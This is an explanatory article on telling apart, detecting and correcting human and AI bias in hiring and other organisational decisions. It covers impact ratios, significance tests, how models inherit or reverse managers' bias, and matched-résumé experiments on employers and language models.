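# AI bias and human bias in organisational decisions: how to tell them apart, detect them and correct them

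## What counts as bias in an organisation's decisions

Organisations decide every day who gets an interview, a loan, a place on a care programme or a visit from a fraud investigator. Staff make some of these decisions and software makes others. Often the decision is a joint one, which a person makes after seeing a model's score or recommendation. Each kind of decision can treat some groups worse than others without good reason. Human bias is a systematic, unjustified difference in treatment that arises in the judgement of staff. AI bias is a systematic, unjustified difference in a model's outputs that arises from its data, its design, its training or the quantity its developers chose to predict. Bias in a joint decision can come from the person, the model or the way the person uses the model's output.

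Protected groups are people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Hiring is the easiest place to start because the usual measures of bias come from employment law, but a bank or a hospital can use the same calculations.

### One application, from advert to offer

Suppose a woman applies to be a payroll clerk at a mid-sized firm. Before she sees the advert, a manager has decided whether the job needs a degree and somebody has chosen where to advertise it, and both decisions have already affected her chances. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters and their use of AI, divides recruitment into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering, so her application arrives only at the third stage, screening.

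According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), applicants usually first meet an algorithm at screening, although vendors sell tools for every stage, from writing job descriptions to analysing video interviews. In the conventional process described in *Better Together* (2025), software scores an applicant's résumé by matching its keywords against the job. A recruiter then uses the score and the application to draw up a shortlist, without a fixed rule or scoring sheet, and the length of the shortlist depends on how many interview slots are free. The shortlist is a joint decision by the software and the recruiter. A hiring manager who knows the work then interviews the applicant and passes or fails her, perhaps over several rounds, before the firm makes an offer. These interview decisions are human decisions, as long as the manager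 has not seen the score.

A model can reject applicants on its own even when a recruiter takes part in screening. If 400 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 50 files with the highest scores, the model alone has rejected the other 350. *Resume-ing Control* also warns, based on earlier research, that much of the real authority lies in how software filters and orders cases before a practitioner steps in.

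Human judgement can also shape what looks like a computer's output. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, follows vacancies through seven stages. An employer sets the requirements, and an agency analyst turns them into filters and search words for the candidate database. The platform runs the search, and the analyst picks a shortlist from the results. Nobody documents the choice of search words, so if a qualified woman is missing from the shortlist, no one can tell afterwards whether the analyst's search words or the platform's ranking left her out.

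### Group differences, errors and bias

Suppose the payroll firm advances 60% of the men who apply and 42% of the women. This group difference does not by itself show bias. The job may require a payroll certificate that a larger share of the men hold, or the firm may have just run a recruitment drive that brought in many women with less experience than its usual female applicants.

Random error is different from bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 in each group could do it well. A hurried recruiter rejects 10 of the capable men and 10 of the capable women for no consistent reason. These 20 mistakes create no gap between the groups. A second recruiter rejects 5 capable men and 15 capable women. The total is the same, so counting mistakes alone would not distinguish the two recruiters, but if the uneven split persists over many rounds of hiring, it is bias.

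Equal rates do not guarantee fairness either. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men and the firm advances 50% of each, it may be holding women to a higher standard. Fairness depends on whether the treatment corresponds to something relevant to the job. The US government's hiring guidelines contain a similar definition. In the wording of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a selection procedure is unfair when one group characteristically gets lower scores and measures of job performance show no matching difference. This definition is hard to apply because an employer can measure the performance only of the people it hired.

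### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a rule or tool appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) matches these terms to direct and indirect discrimination in European law, and explains that indirect discrimination depends only on a practice's effect, regardless of intent.

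Staff and models are each capable of both kinds of bias. A manager who marks mothers down but not fathers commits disparate treatment, and so does an employer whose model takes sex as an input and lowers women's scores because of it. A minimum height requirement excludes more women than men, whoever applies it. A model with no information about sex can have a similar effect if it lowers scores for career breaks. Proxies, which are variables that stand in for others, make the two kinds of bias harder to tell apart. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, and Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a firm could deliberately choose such a variable to exclude a group while appearing neutral.

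A disparate impact is not automatically unlawful, because the practice that causes it may be justified. Raghavan and Kim set out the three steps of a US case in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The claimant first shows, usually with statistics, that a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the practice pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

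### The selection rate, the impact ratio and the role of chance

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the organisation advances, approves or chooses. To get the impact ratio, divide one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For the payroll firm:

impact ratio = 42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

In 1978 the EEOC and other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a group. The payroll firm's ratio is below 0.8.

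The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that can easily mislead when numbers are small. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75, which is below four-fifths. Had the employer hired one more black applicant in place of a white one, the black rate would have been 20% and the white rate just under 19%. Because one hire can reverse the result, the agencies do not assume adverse impact in such a case without further evidence.

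A significance test deals with this problem. It asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the employer were really selecting from both groups at the same rate. The two-proportion test divides the observed gap by the typical size of a chance gap:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, analysts call a gap statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Because n₁ and n₂ are inside the square root, the same gap in rates moves z further from 0 as the groups grow.

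| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Chance of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% and 42% | 0.70 | 1.80 | 7% |
| 100 | 60% and 42% | 0.70 | 2.55 | 1% |
| 100 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 1.63 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 60% and 54% | 0.90 | 2.71 | 0.7% |

The rates of 30% and 20% come from Raghavan and Kim, who compare a firm with 100 applicants of each sex to one with 10 of each. They rightly call the gap more meaningful at the larger firm, but even there it is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The formula is unreliable for groups as small as 10, so analysts use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly. Courts also use the chi-squared test, which in its basic form is equivalent to the two-proportion test when there are two groups.

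A significance test often fails to confirm a large, real difference in a small sample, which is the reason the EEOC gave in 1979 for relying mainly on the four-fifths rule. But the test can also show that a low ratio based on a handful of hires could be due to chance, or that a large employer's gap is too consistent to be luck even though its ratio is above 0.8. The evidence of adverse impact is clearest when the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also statistically significant.

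A gap should also matter in practice. The EEOC gives the example of a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record, which it supposes would disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would treat the rule as having an adverse impact. When nearly everyone passes, the impact ratio can be close to 1 even if one group is rejected much more often than another.

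The guidelines may not remain in force. After a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 called them unlawful, the federal personnel office (OPM, 2026) removed references to them from its regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines' interpretive portions. The four-fifths ratio can still be calculated if the guidelines are rescinded. Raghavan and Kim point out that courts never adopted four-fifths as the legal test and have generally preferred tests of statistical significance.

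When a process has several stages, an applicant has to pass all of them, so the ratios multiply. Suppose the payroll firm's hiring manager passes 50% of the men on the shortlist and 60% of the women. Overall, 30% of the male applicants and about 25% of the female applicants get through, so the ratio rises from 0.70 at screening to 0.84 at the end. Under the guidelines, the agencies look at the whole process first and usually leave the components alone if the total shows no adverse impact, so they would probably never look at this firm's screening stage. Small gaps can also build up. Three stages with a ratio of 0.9 each give 0.73 overall.

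### How a model arrives at a score

A predictive model is a formula that turns facts about a case into a number. Its developers start with records of past applicants. Each record contains inputs, such as qualifications and years of experience, and a target, which is the outcome the developers want to predict. In the simplest models, the formula multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Training starts with arbitrary weights, compares the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, repeating this until further adjustment barely improves the predictions. The developers then fix the weights and use the formula to score new applicants. Someone still has to decide how to use the scores, for instance by setting a pass mark or taking the top 50.

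A score's meaning depends on what the system was trained to predict. Employers want to know who will do the job well, but software suppliers often have no data on job performance. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) gives the example of LinkedIn Recruiter, a tool for finding candidates. Its developers train the recommendation algorithm on recruiters' decisions because they cannot observe how candidates later perform. A high score from such a system means it predicts that recruiters would pick the candidate. If those recruiters were biased, accurate predictions will tend to reproduce their bias.

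A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has a different training target. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. In later stages, called post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and behave as they intend. None of this requires a file of past hires. An employer using the model to screen applicants gives it the job description and the résumés, and instructs it to rate or rank them.

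An auditor of a conventional predictive model can ask for the past cases, the list of inputs and the target. With a language model, anyone can read the employer's criteria in the written instruction, but the rating also depends on associations that the model learned from its training text and that nobody wrote down. A conventional model uses only the inputs on its list, while a language model takes in the whole résumé, including the applicant's name, hobbies and phrasing. The language model's rating may also shift when the employer rewords the instruction. The two technologies overlap, since many résumé screeners use a smaller language model to extract and match text before another component produces the score.

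### Staff, model or both

When a process disadvantages a group, the right remedy depends on whether the cause is the staff, the model or their combination. The payroll firm's ratio of 0.70 has at least three possible explanations. The scores may be fair while the recruiter marks women down, in which case a better model would change nothing. The model may give capable women low scores that the recruiter follows, in which case a course on prejudice for the recruiter would not address the cause. Or the scores may be fair, and the recruiter fair when working without them, but the recruiter overrides low scores more readily for men than for women. The shortlist alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. With the scores as well, an investigator can check whether men and women with the same score fared equally, but that check does not show whether the scores were right.

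## Where human bias and AI bias come from, and how theory separates them

The payroll firm's impact ratio of 0.70 could come from its recruiter, its model or the way the recruiter uses the model's scores. The remedy depends on the cause. An employer who dislikes a group poses a different problem from one who misjudges it, and a model trained on too few examples of women needs a different correction from one trained to predict the wrong outcome.

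### Causes of human bias

Economists usually distinguish between taste-based and statistical discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, an employer values two equally productive people differently because of the groups they belong to. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, traces this theory to Gary Becker's 1957 model, in which employers dislike hiring Black workers and act as if each such hire cost them extra.

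Kenneth Arrow objected that competition should drive prejudiced employers out, because an unprejudiced firm can hire good workers whom others undervalue and earn more. Later models explain how prejudice can survive. When finding a job takes time, a Black applicant who expects some employers to turn her away has reason to accept a lower offer, so even unprejudiced employers have an incentive to offer her less.

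In statistical discrimination, the employer dislikes nobody but treats group membership as a clue to productivity. Edmund Phelps modelled this in 1972. An employer sees only an imperfect signal of an applicant's productivity, such as a test score, and combines it with the average for the applicant's group:

expected productivity = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more reliable test. In the standard version, w is the variance of productivity within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's error. Suppose w is 0.6, two applicants both score 70, and their groups average 60 and 50. The employer expects 66 from the first and 62 from the second. A gap can also appear when the group averages are equal. If both groups average 60 but the test is less reliable for the second group, so that its w is 0.4,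 the employer expects 66 from the first applicant and 64 from the second.

In Arrow's 1973 version, employers' expectations can create the differences they expect. If employers assume that few women have trained for a skilled job, they offer women fewer such jobs, so women have less reason to train and the assumption comes true.

A correct belief about group averages is not a legal defence for discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a firm that prefers men as managers because women have tended to leave sooner. This is disparate treatment even if the firm's records confirm the difference. Beliefs about groups can also be wrong, because people may judge a group by the traits that most distinguish it from others, even if few of its members have them. Evaluators who rely on earlier evaluations can also pass on someone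 else's prejudice without being prejudiced themselves.

Some bias may involve no conscious belief. Kleinberg and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often choose automatically and construct their reasons afterwards. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which hiring managers spent about six seconds on each résumé and 80% of that time on six items, including the name. Psychologists try to measure automatic associations with implicit association tests, which time how quickly people pair groups with words.

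People are also inconsistent. Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, names tiredness and distraction by irrelevant facts as causes. She cites research that found an extra inch of height was associated with $789 more in annual salary, after controlling for sex and age. Inconsistency can hide bias. If one recruiter favours men by ten percentage points and another favours women by ten, the firm's totals may show no gap even though both treat applicants unfairly.

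### Causes of AI bias

What people call "the algorithm" is usually two algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues call the one that scores applicants the screener, and the one that produces the screener from past data the trainer. People choose the past cases, the target and the available inputs. If the training is run properly, those choices determine the screener, so an investigator should look for the source of bias in them. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) adds the people who write the code as a possible source. This field experiment starts from the view that biased data and biased programmers probably both contribute, and it is designed to measure how much each does.

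Unrepresentative data is one cause of AI bias. If a firm has hired few women, it has few examples of women's performance to train a model on, so the model will predict their performance less accurately. The examples may also come from unusual conditions. If the firm's women work in a hostile environment, their recorded performance may be lower than it would be elsewhere, and the model will predict low performance for women who apply later. An employer could even bias the data on purpose by hiring the least productive minority applicants for a while and training a model on the results.

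The target a model is trained to predict can be biased in two ways. It may record a human judgement that could be prejudiced, such as a manager's rating, a customer's review or the recruiters' decisions behind LinkedIn Recruiter. Or it may measure the wrong thing. For example, a data-entry firm could train a model to predict hours at the desk instead of the amount of data entered, which would disadvantage women if they have more duties at home. Similarly, a widely used US health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a substitute for illness. It understated the needs of Black patients because the health-care system spends less on them.

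Missing inputs can cause bias. Suppose an employer records which secondary school each applicant attended but not their grades. A model trained on this data cannot identify strong pupils from weak schools. In the United States, minority pupils disproportionately attend these schools.

An input can also act as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that may not consider marital status but knows whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. Together, these facts explain all the variation in the risk of default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the surname and account data lose all their predictive power, which shows that they were only proxies for divorce. Fagan proposes that lenders drop a proxy whenever they can do so without losing accuracy.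 Real cases are harder because most variables that correlate with a protected characteristic also have some predictive power of their own.

A training algorithm optimises only the objective that its developers set. If 90% of past employees are men, the formula with the smallest total error may fit men well and women badly. In the lecture *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) called algorithms "inherently literal objects" and argued that an organisation that wants equitable results has to make equity part of the objective.

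Language models can acquire bias from their training text and again in post-training. Developers commonly collect ratings of alternative answers and train the model to produce the kind raters prefer, so the raters' assumptions can influence it. Efforts to remove prejudice against a group could also overshoot and make the model favour that group. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) warn that generative AI used in hiring might emphasise vague ideas of "leadership" or "fit" in ways that disadvantage some groups.

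Finally, a model can become biased when an organisation uses it outside the setting developers built it for. Kleinberg and colleagues describe public agencies that buy a model and then cannot afford the updates. They borrow the term "zombie predictions" for the outdated model's predictions, which reflect conditions that no longer hold.

### How a model inherits a manager's bias

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a firm, and 500 in each group can do the job. Managers hire 80% of the able A applicants, 50% of the able B applicants and nobody else. That makes 400 hires from A and 250 from B, an impact ratio of 0.63.

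The firm then trains a model to predict who gets hired. The data includes an accurate test of ability and a proxy that reveals each applicant's group. The model gives able A applicants a score of 0.8, able B applicants 0.5 and everyone else 0. Next year a similar set of people applies. The firm selects everyone with a score above 0.6, which means all 500 able A applicants and no one from B.

The model's predictions are accurate, since managers did hire able B applicants half the time. But the cut-off leaves able B applicants with no chance of selection, rather than a lower one. If the firm instead fills the same 650 places as before with the highest scorers, it takes all 500 able A applicants and 150 of the able B applicants. This outcome is less extreme, but still worse for B than the managers' decisions.

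| Who or what selects | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 400 | 250 | 0.63 |
| Model predicting "hired", scores above 0.6 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, 650 highest scores | 500 | 150 | 0.30 |
| Model predicting "hired" with no clue to group, scores above 0.6 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Model predicting job performance, scores above 0.6 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |

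Removing all information that reveals an applicant's group solves the problem here. The model can then learn only that managers hired 650 of the 1,000 able applicants, so it gives each of them a score of 0.65. This works because the ability test is equally accurate for both groups.

Hiding people's gender or race from a model can do harm when another input is biased. Kleinberg and colleagues describe managers whose ratings of men are informative but who give every woman the lowest rating. A model without data on gender uses the low ratings as if they were accurate, while a model with that data can learn to disregard them. In a simulation based on a US survey of students, the researchers held the share of admitted students with low college grades at 14%. Black students made up 7% of the admitted class under a model that ignored race and 19% under one that used it. The survey sample included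 only 469 Black students, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that US courts would be very uncomfortable with a model that considers race.

The last row of the table depends on good performance data. Suppose the firm gives trial contracts to a random sample of applicants, and the able ones do well regardless of group. A model trained on these results gives able applicants from groups A and B the same high score. But if the firm knows only how its past hires performed, every record is a success, because managers hired only able people. The model then cannot learn to tell able applicants from the rest and would score all 2,000 alike. And if "performance" means a rating by the same managers, the model can learn their bias from the ratings.

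### When biased data favours the disadvantaged group

Employers see performance only for the people they hire, and lenders see repayments only on the loans they grant. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) show that it can produce a surprising result, using a model of a prejudiced decision-maker who has information that the data lacks.

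In a hypothetical example, applicants from groups A and B have identical résumés, but interviews reveal how likely each applicant is to succeed. In each group, a quarter have a 20% chance, a quarter 40%, a quarter 60% and a quarter 80%. A prejudiced manager hires A applicants with a chance of at least 40% but requires at least 60% from B applicants. Among those hired, 60% of the A group and 70% of the B group succeed. An algorithm trained on these hires uses the résumés but not the interviews, so it predicts 60% for A and 70% for B. If the manager were more prejudiced and required an 80% chance from B applicants, the algorithm's predictions would favour B even more.

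Rambachan and Roth call this effect bias reversal, and they prove that it depends on what the algorithm predicts and whose records it uses. Applied to hiring, their results are as follows:

| Target | Training data | Effect of greater prejudice against a group |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | People the firm hired | The group's scores rise |
| Being hired | All applicants | The group's scores fall |
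| Being hired and performing well | All applicants | The group's scores fall |

They illustrated the theory with New York police data on more than 350,000 pedestrian searches. They selectively removed searches to create training sets with different degrees of bias against African Americans, and trained algorithms on each. As the bias grew, the algorithm that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the algorithms with the other two targets placed more there. The simulation shows that the effect appears with realistic data, but the researchers built the bias into the data themselves.

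The theory assumes that the decision-maker sets a higher bar for one group and that the data records outcomes fairly. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only those who interview badly. Women hired this way tend to perform worse than their résumés suggest, and a model trained on them will underrate future female applicants. Reversal is also less certain when the model has only a weak proxy for group. Predicting a model's bias therefore requires knowing what form the human bias took.

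Commercial pressure will not reliably lead firms to choose algorithms with reversed bias over those with inherited bias. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares the success of firms using each kind. Beyond a certain level of prejudice in the training data, the firm using the algorithm with inherited bias does better.

### Splitting a gap between the model and the staff

Suppose a model recommends 50% of A applicants and 45% of B applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Staff then advance 60% of the recommended A applicants and 48% of the recommended B applicants, a ratio of 0.80. Overall, 30% of A and 21.6% of B applicants advance, so the impact ratio is 0.72.

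Because the ratios multiply, an analyst can use logarithms to turn them into a sum:

ln 0.90 + ln 0.80 = ln 0.72

−0.105 − 0.223 = −0.329 (the figures are rounded)

On these figures, the model accounts for 32% of the gap and the staff for 68%, so the firm would do better to start with its staff.

This conclusion could be wrong if the scores influence the recruiter. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the model recommends 500 from A and 450 from B. Of the recommended A applicants, 250 have high scores and 250 only just pass. For B, the figures are 90 and 360. The recruiter advances 80% of applicants with high scores and 40% of those who only just pass. That gives 300 from A and 216 from B, which matches the rates above. The logarithmic calculation still attributes 68% of the gap to the recruiter, although the recruiter treated applicants with the same score alike. The model created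 the whole gap, partly through its recommendations and partly through the scores it attached to them. To separate the model's influence from the recruiter's, the firm would need to know what the recruiter would have decided without the scores.

The model's share also needs examining, because part of a gap in scores may reflect real differences between the applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the gap always breaks down as follows:

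gap in scores = true gap + effect of the target + effect of the inputs + effect of the training

Suppose A applicants would on average be 2 points more productive than B applicants on a 100-point scale. The firm trains its model on managers' ratings, which show a gap of 5 points, so the choice of target adds 3 points. The best possible predictions of those ratings from the available inputs have a gap of 6 points, so the inputs add 1 point. The trained model's predictions have a gap of 6.5 points, so the training adds 0.5 points.

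Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* that changing the algorithm may leave the true gap in place, because conditions outside the algorithm cause that gap.

The equation is true by definition, but it is hard to use because nobody knows the true productivity of every applicant. It can also excuse the employer for differences the employer caused. If a hostile workplace makes women less productive, the resulting difference counts as part of the true gap.

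### The case that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to show why she was rejected, and a gap in selection rates is not enough to establish the reason. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this problem is much harder when a person made the decision. A manager may lie or may not know the reason, and even an honest manager cannot reliably say what would have happened if the applicant had been a man. Statistics are also of limited help. If a firm has filled a job ten times in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, there are too few comparable cases.

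An investigator can test a model by changing one feature of an application, running the model again and checking whether the score changes, and can repeat this for thousands of people. Reading the code would not be enough, because the only general way to find out what a program does is to run it.

The design choices also leave evidence. Suppose an employer trains a model to predict punctuality, which disadvantages women, and claims to value punctuality most. Years of appraisals and promotions may show otherwise. Outsiders can also retrain the model on the same data, and if their version is much more accurate than the firm's, the firm was careless or tampered with the result. They can also invent a set of applicants in which the Black candidates are more productive and check whether the firm's model still prefers the white ones.

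Algorithms also help people look for a less discriminatory alternative, whose existence can decide a US disparate impact case. With a model, both sides can calculate how much predicted job performance the employer would lose for each reduction in the gap between groups, but whether to accept that loss is a value judgement.

All this depends on the organisation keeping the training data, target, inputs, training procedure and finished model, and making them available. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and they warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. In the later *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues repeat that algorithms "as applied today" can increase the risk of discrimination.

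The argument concerns models that an organisation trains on its own records, and only part of it applies to language models. An employer can still change a name in a résumé and run the language model again, but neither the employer nor a claimant could realistically repeat the training. The employer should at least keep a record of its instructions to the model and the version it used, because a supplier's update can change the results.

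### The claim that algorithms are also easier to fix

Detecting bias does not remove it. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) argues for the claim in his title by comparing two studies he co-authored. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand spent months sending fictitious résumés to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interview, but this average could not show which firms discriminated. The second was the study of the health-care algorithm, which he describes as a statistical exercise that needed "neither stealth nor resourcefulness".

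The remedies also differed. Mullainathan's team and the manufacturer each built a prototype to correct the algorithm, whereas Mullainathan describes the effect of implicit bias training as modest at best. He illustrates the difference with a portrait of his family taken with equipment calibrated for white skin, in which their faces barely showed. He argues that a camera with that fault is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

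Two studies are a narrow basis for a general claim, and these two favour the algorithm. In his lecture, Mullainathan said researchers can very rarely study such an algorithm from the inside, as his team did. The manufacturer also cooperated. For human bias, he considers only attempts to change people's minds, but an employer can instead change the procedure, for instance by hiding names from recruiters. A software update should be compared with a procedural change like this.

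Mullainathan says his claim holds only if organisations store the data used to build and test their algorithms and if a well-funded regulator employs trained auditors to examine it. He wrote in 2019 that such regulation did not exist.

### Is AI bias just human bias at one remove?

People choose a model's data, target and uses, so a critic can object that human bias and AI bias can't be soundly distinguished. Logg comes close to this view, arguing that calling an algorithm biased treats it like a person and takes the blame away from the managers whose decisions it learned from. She compares blaming the algorithm to blaming a mirror for the bruise on your forehead.

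Logg's main example is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed and abandoned. Amazon built 500 models to find what predicted success, which it defined as being hired. The models associated success with words such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared mostly on men's résumés. Logg concludes that Amazon had discovered a bias in its past hiring and could have used this to improve its hiring, for instance by removing such words before recruiters read the résumés.

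The objection is right about responsibility, and Kleinberg and colleagues agree with much of it. They call the people who build algorithms the "Achilles' heel" of those algorithms. But a mirror is a poor comparison, because a model can change the bias in its data. In the example with 1,000 applicants per group, the model turned a ratio of 0.63 into 0, and Rambachan and Roth show that a model can also reverse the prejudice in its data. Logg herself says that algorithms magnify patterns. A model can also be biased without a prejudiced person behind it, for example when it is less accurate for a small group because it has few examples from that group.

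Her reading of the Amazon case also goes beyond the evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that a training algorithm selects whatever predicts the target, whether or not it is a cause. The word "executed" may have influenced recruiters, or it may have been a proxy for sex or some other feature of the résumés. A model trained on past decisions can help identify where to look for human bias, but confirming that bias requires a separate test of the recruiters.

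The people who design a model remain responsible for its bias, just as managers are responsible for the bias of their staff. Distinguishing AI bias from human bias helps an organisation identify where it can intervene, since a remedy for one can leave the other in place.

### Do scale and secrecy cancel the advantage?

A biased manager affects the people who apply to one department, while the health-care algorithm affected about 100 million people by Mullainathan's estimate. Widespread use of one model also makes second chances less likely. Suppose ten employers each reject a capable applicant half the time, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all ten reject her is about 0.1%. If all ten use the same model and the same cut-off, it is 50%. When someone is rejected from every position they apply for, this is called systemic rejection, and one shared model is more likely to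 cause it than people with different prejudices.

Suppliers also have reason to keep their models secret because, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, they fear that disclosure will reduce an algorithm's value. Rambachan and colleagues add that suppliers and their customers may not share society's aims. A hospital that wants to control spending may think its algorithm should predict cost, even if the public would prefer it to predict illness.

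Defenders of AI can reply that scale makes bias easier to measure and lets one correction reach everyone. They can also point out that the law could limit secrecy. Kleinberg and colleagues note that after the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Mullainathan adds that financial regulators obtain such records while preserving commercial secrecy.

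These replies show that the problem has a solution, but the solution helps no one until a legislature adopts it. In the meantime, a secret model can do more harm than a single biased manager, because it repeats its mistake for every customer and the people it affects cannot examine it.

### The organisation around the model

A third objection is that separating the model from the staff leaves out the institution around them. The sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager, whose argument Onuchic discusses, criticise economists for overlooking discrimination that comes from an organisation's rules or from people following the law. Such discrimination can occur without prejudice or guesses based on group averages. Social norms can have a similar effect. In one model that Onuchic surveys, people refuse partners from other groups only because they fear their own group would punish them for accepting.

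The US case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* is a clear example of a discriminatory rule. In 1955 the company began to require a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. A statistician who compared only employees with the same education could have found no racial gap, because that comparison removes the effect of the rule.

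Jung and colleagues offer a partial answer. They first use all available information to estimate what matters for the decision, such as an applicant's productivity. They then check whether people from different groups with the same estimate are treated the same. A diploma counts only as far as it predicts productivity. The method works for decisions made by staff, models or both together, and it requires no proof of intent.

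It was tested on 2.2 million police stops in New York. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, officers were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white ones. Among people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points. The records show whether someone had a weapon only if officers frisked them, so the risk estimates may be wrong. But the gap remained large even when the estimates were allowed to be off by half the average rate at which frisks found weapons.

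Even this method covers only people who appear in the records. It leaves out women who never applied because of the firm's reputation, and it does not explain why women who work there perform worse. To study those effects, an investigator has to look at recruitment, working conditions and promotion as well as the decision.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories and objections lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

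- If staff judge people by group averages, reliable information about individuals should shrink the gap. If staff dislike the group, much of the gap should remain.
- For the same applicants, a model trained on past hiring decisions should usually show a larger gap than one trained on a fair measure of performance.
- Changing only the name on an application should reveal bias in one particular model quickly. The same test should need many more applications to identify one particular biased employer.
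- If scores influence staff, changing the scores at random should change how staff treat otherwise identical applicants.
- Investigators with access to the data and the model should find causes that investigators with access only to the decisions miss.
- If algorithms are easier to fix, corrections to them should reduce the gap in final decisions, as well as in scores, by more than the best changes to human procedures do, and the improvement should last.
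- Employers that share a model should reject the same people more often than employers that decide separately.

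## Experiments that send matched applications to employers and to language models

A matched-application experiment is the most direct way to find out whether a signal such as a name affects a decision. Researchers send applications that are equivalent except for that signal and compare the responses. Economists developed the method to test employers, but it also works on language models with few changes, so it allows an unusually close comparison of human and AI bias.

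### How the experiment works

1. Researchers write realistic résumés that fit the advertised job.
2. They choose names that people strongly associate with one group, such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington.
3. They assign the names to the résumés at random.
4. They send the applications to employers, or put each one in a prompt with the job advert and ask a model for a decision.
5. They compare how often each group gets a positive response.

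Random assignment makes the result convincing. Employers know more about applicants than researchers do, so ordinary hiring records can't prove that two people looked equally good to the employer. When researchers assign names to résumés at random, strong and weak résumés are spread evenly across the groups, so a persistent gap must come from the names.

An employer would notice two copies of one résumé, so experiments on employers use different résumés of similar quality. A model can judge each prompt separately, which lets researchers submit the same résumé twice and change only the name. Both designs test for disparate treatment.

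### What employers did with matched applications

The best-known experiment of this kind is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, usually with two stronger and two weaker résumés. One résumé in each pair had a Black-sounding name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then checked in public places in Chicago which race people associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not recognise as Black even though the birth records showed them to be distinctively so.

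Researchers sent employers 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names and 2,435 with Black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.67. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name increased callbacks by the same amount as eight more years of experience.

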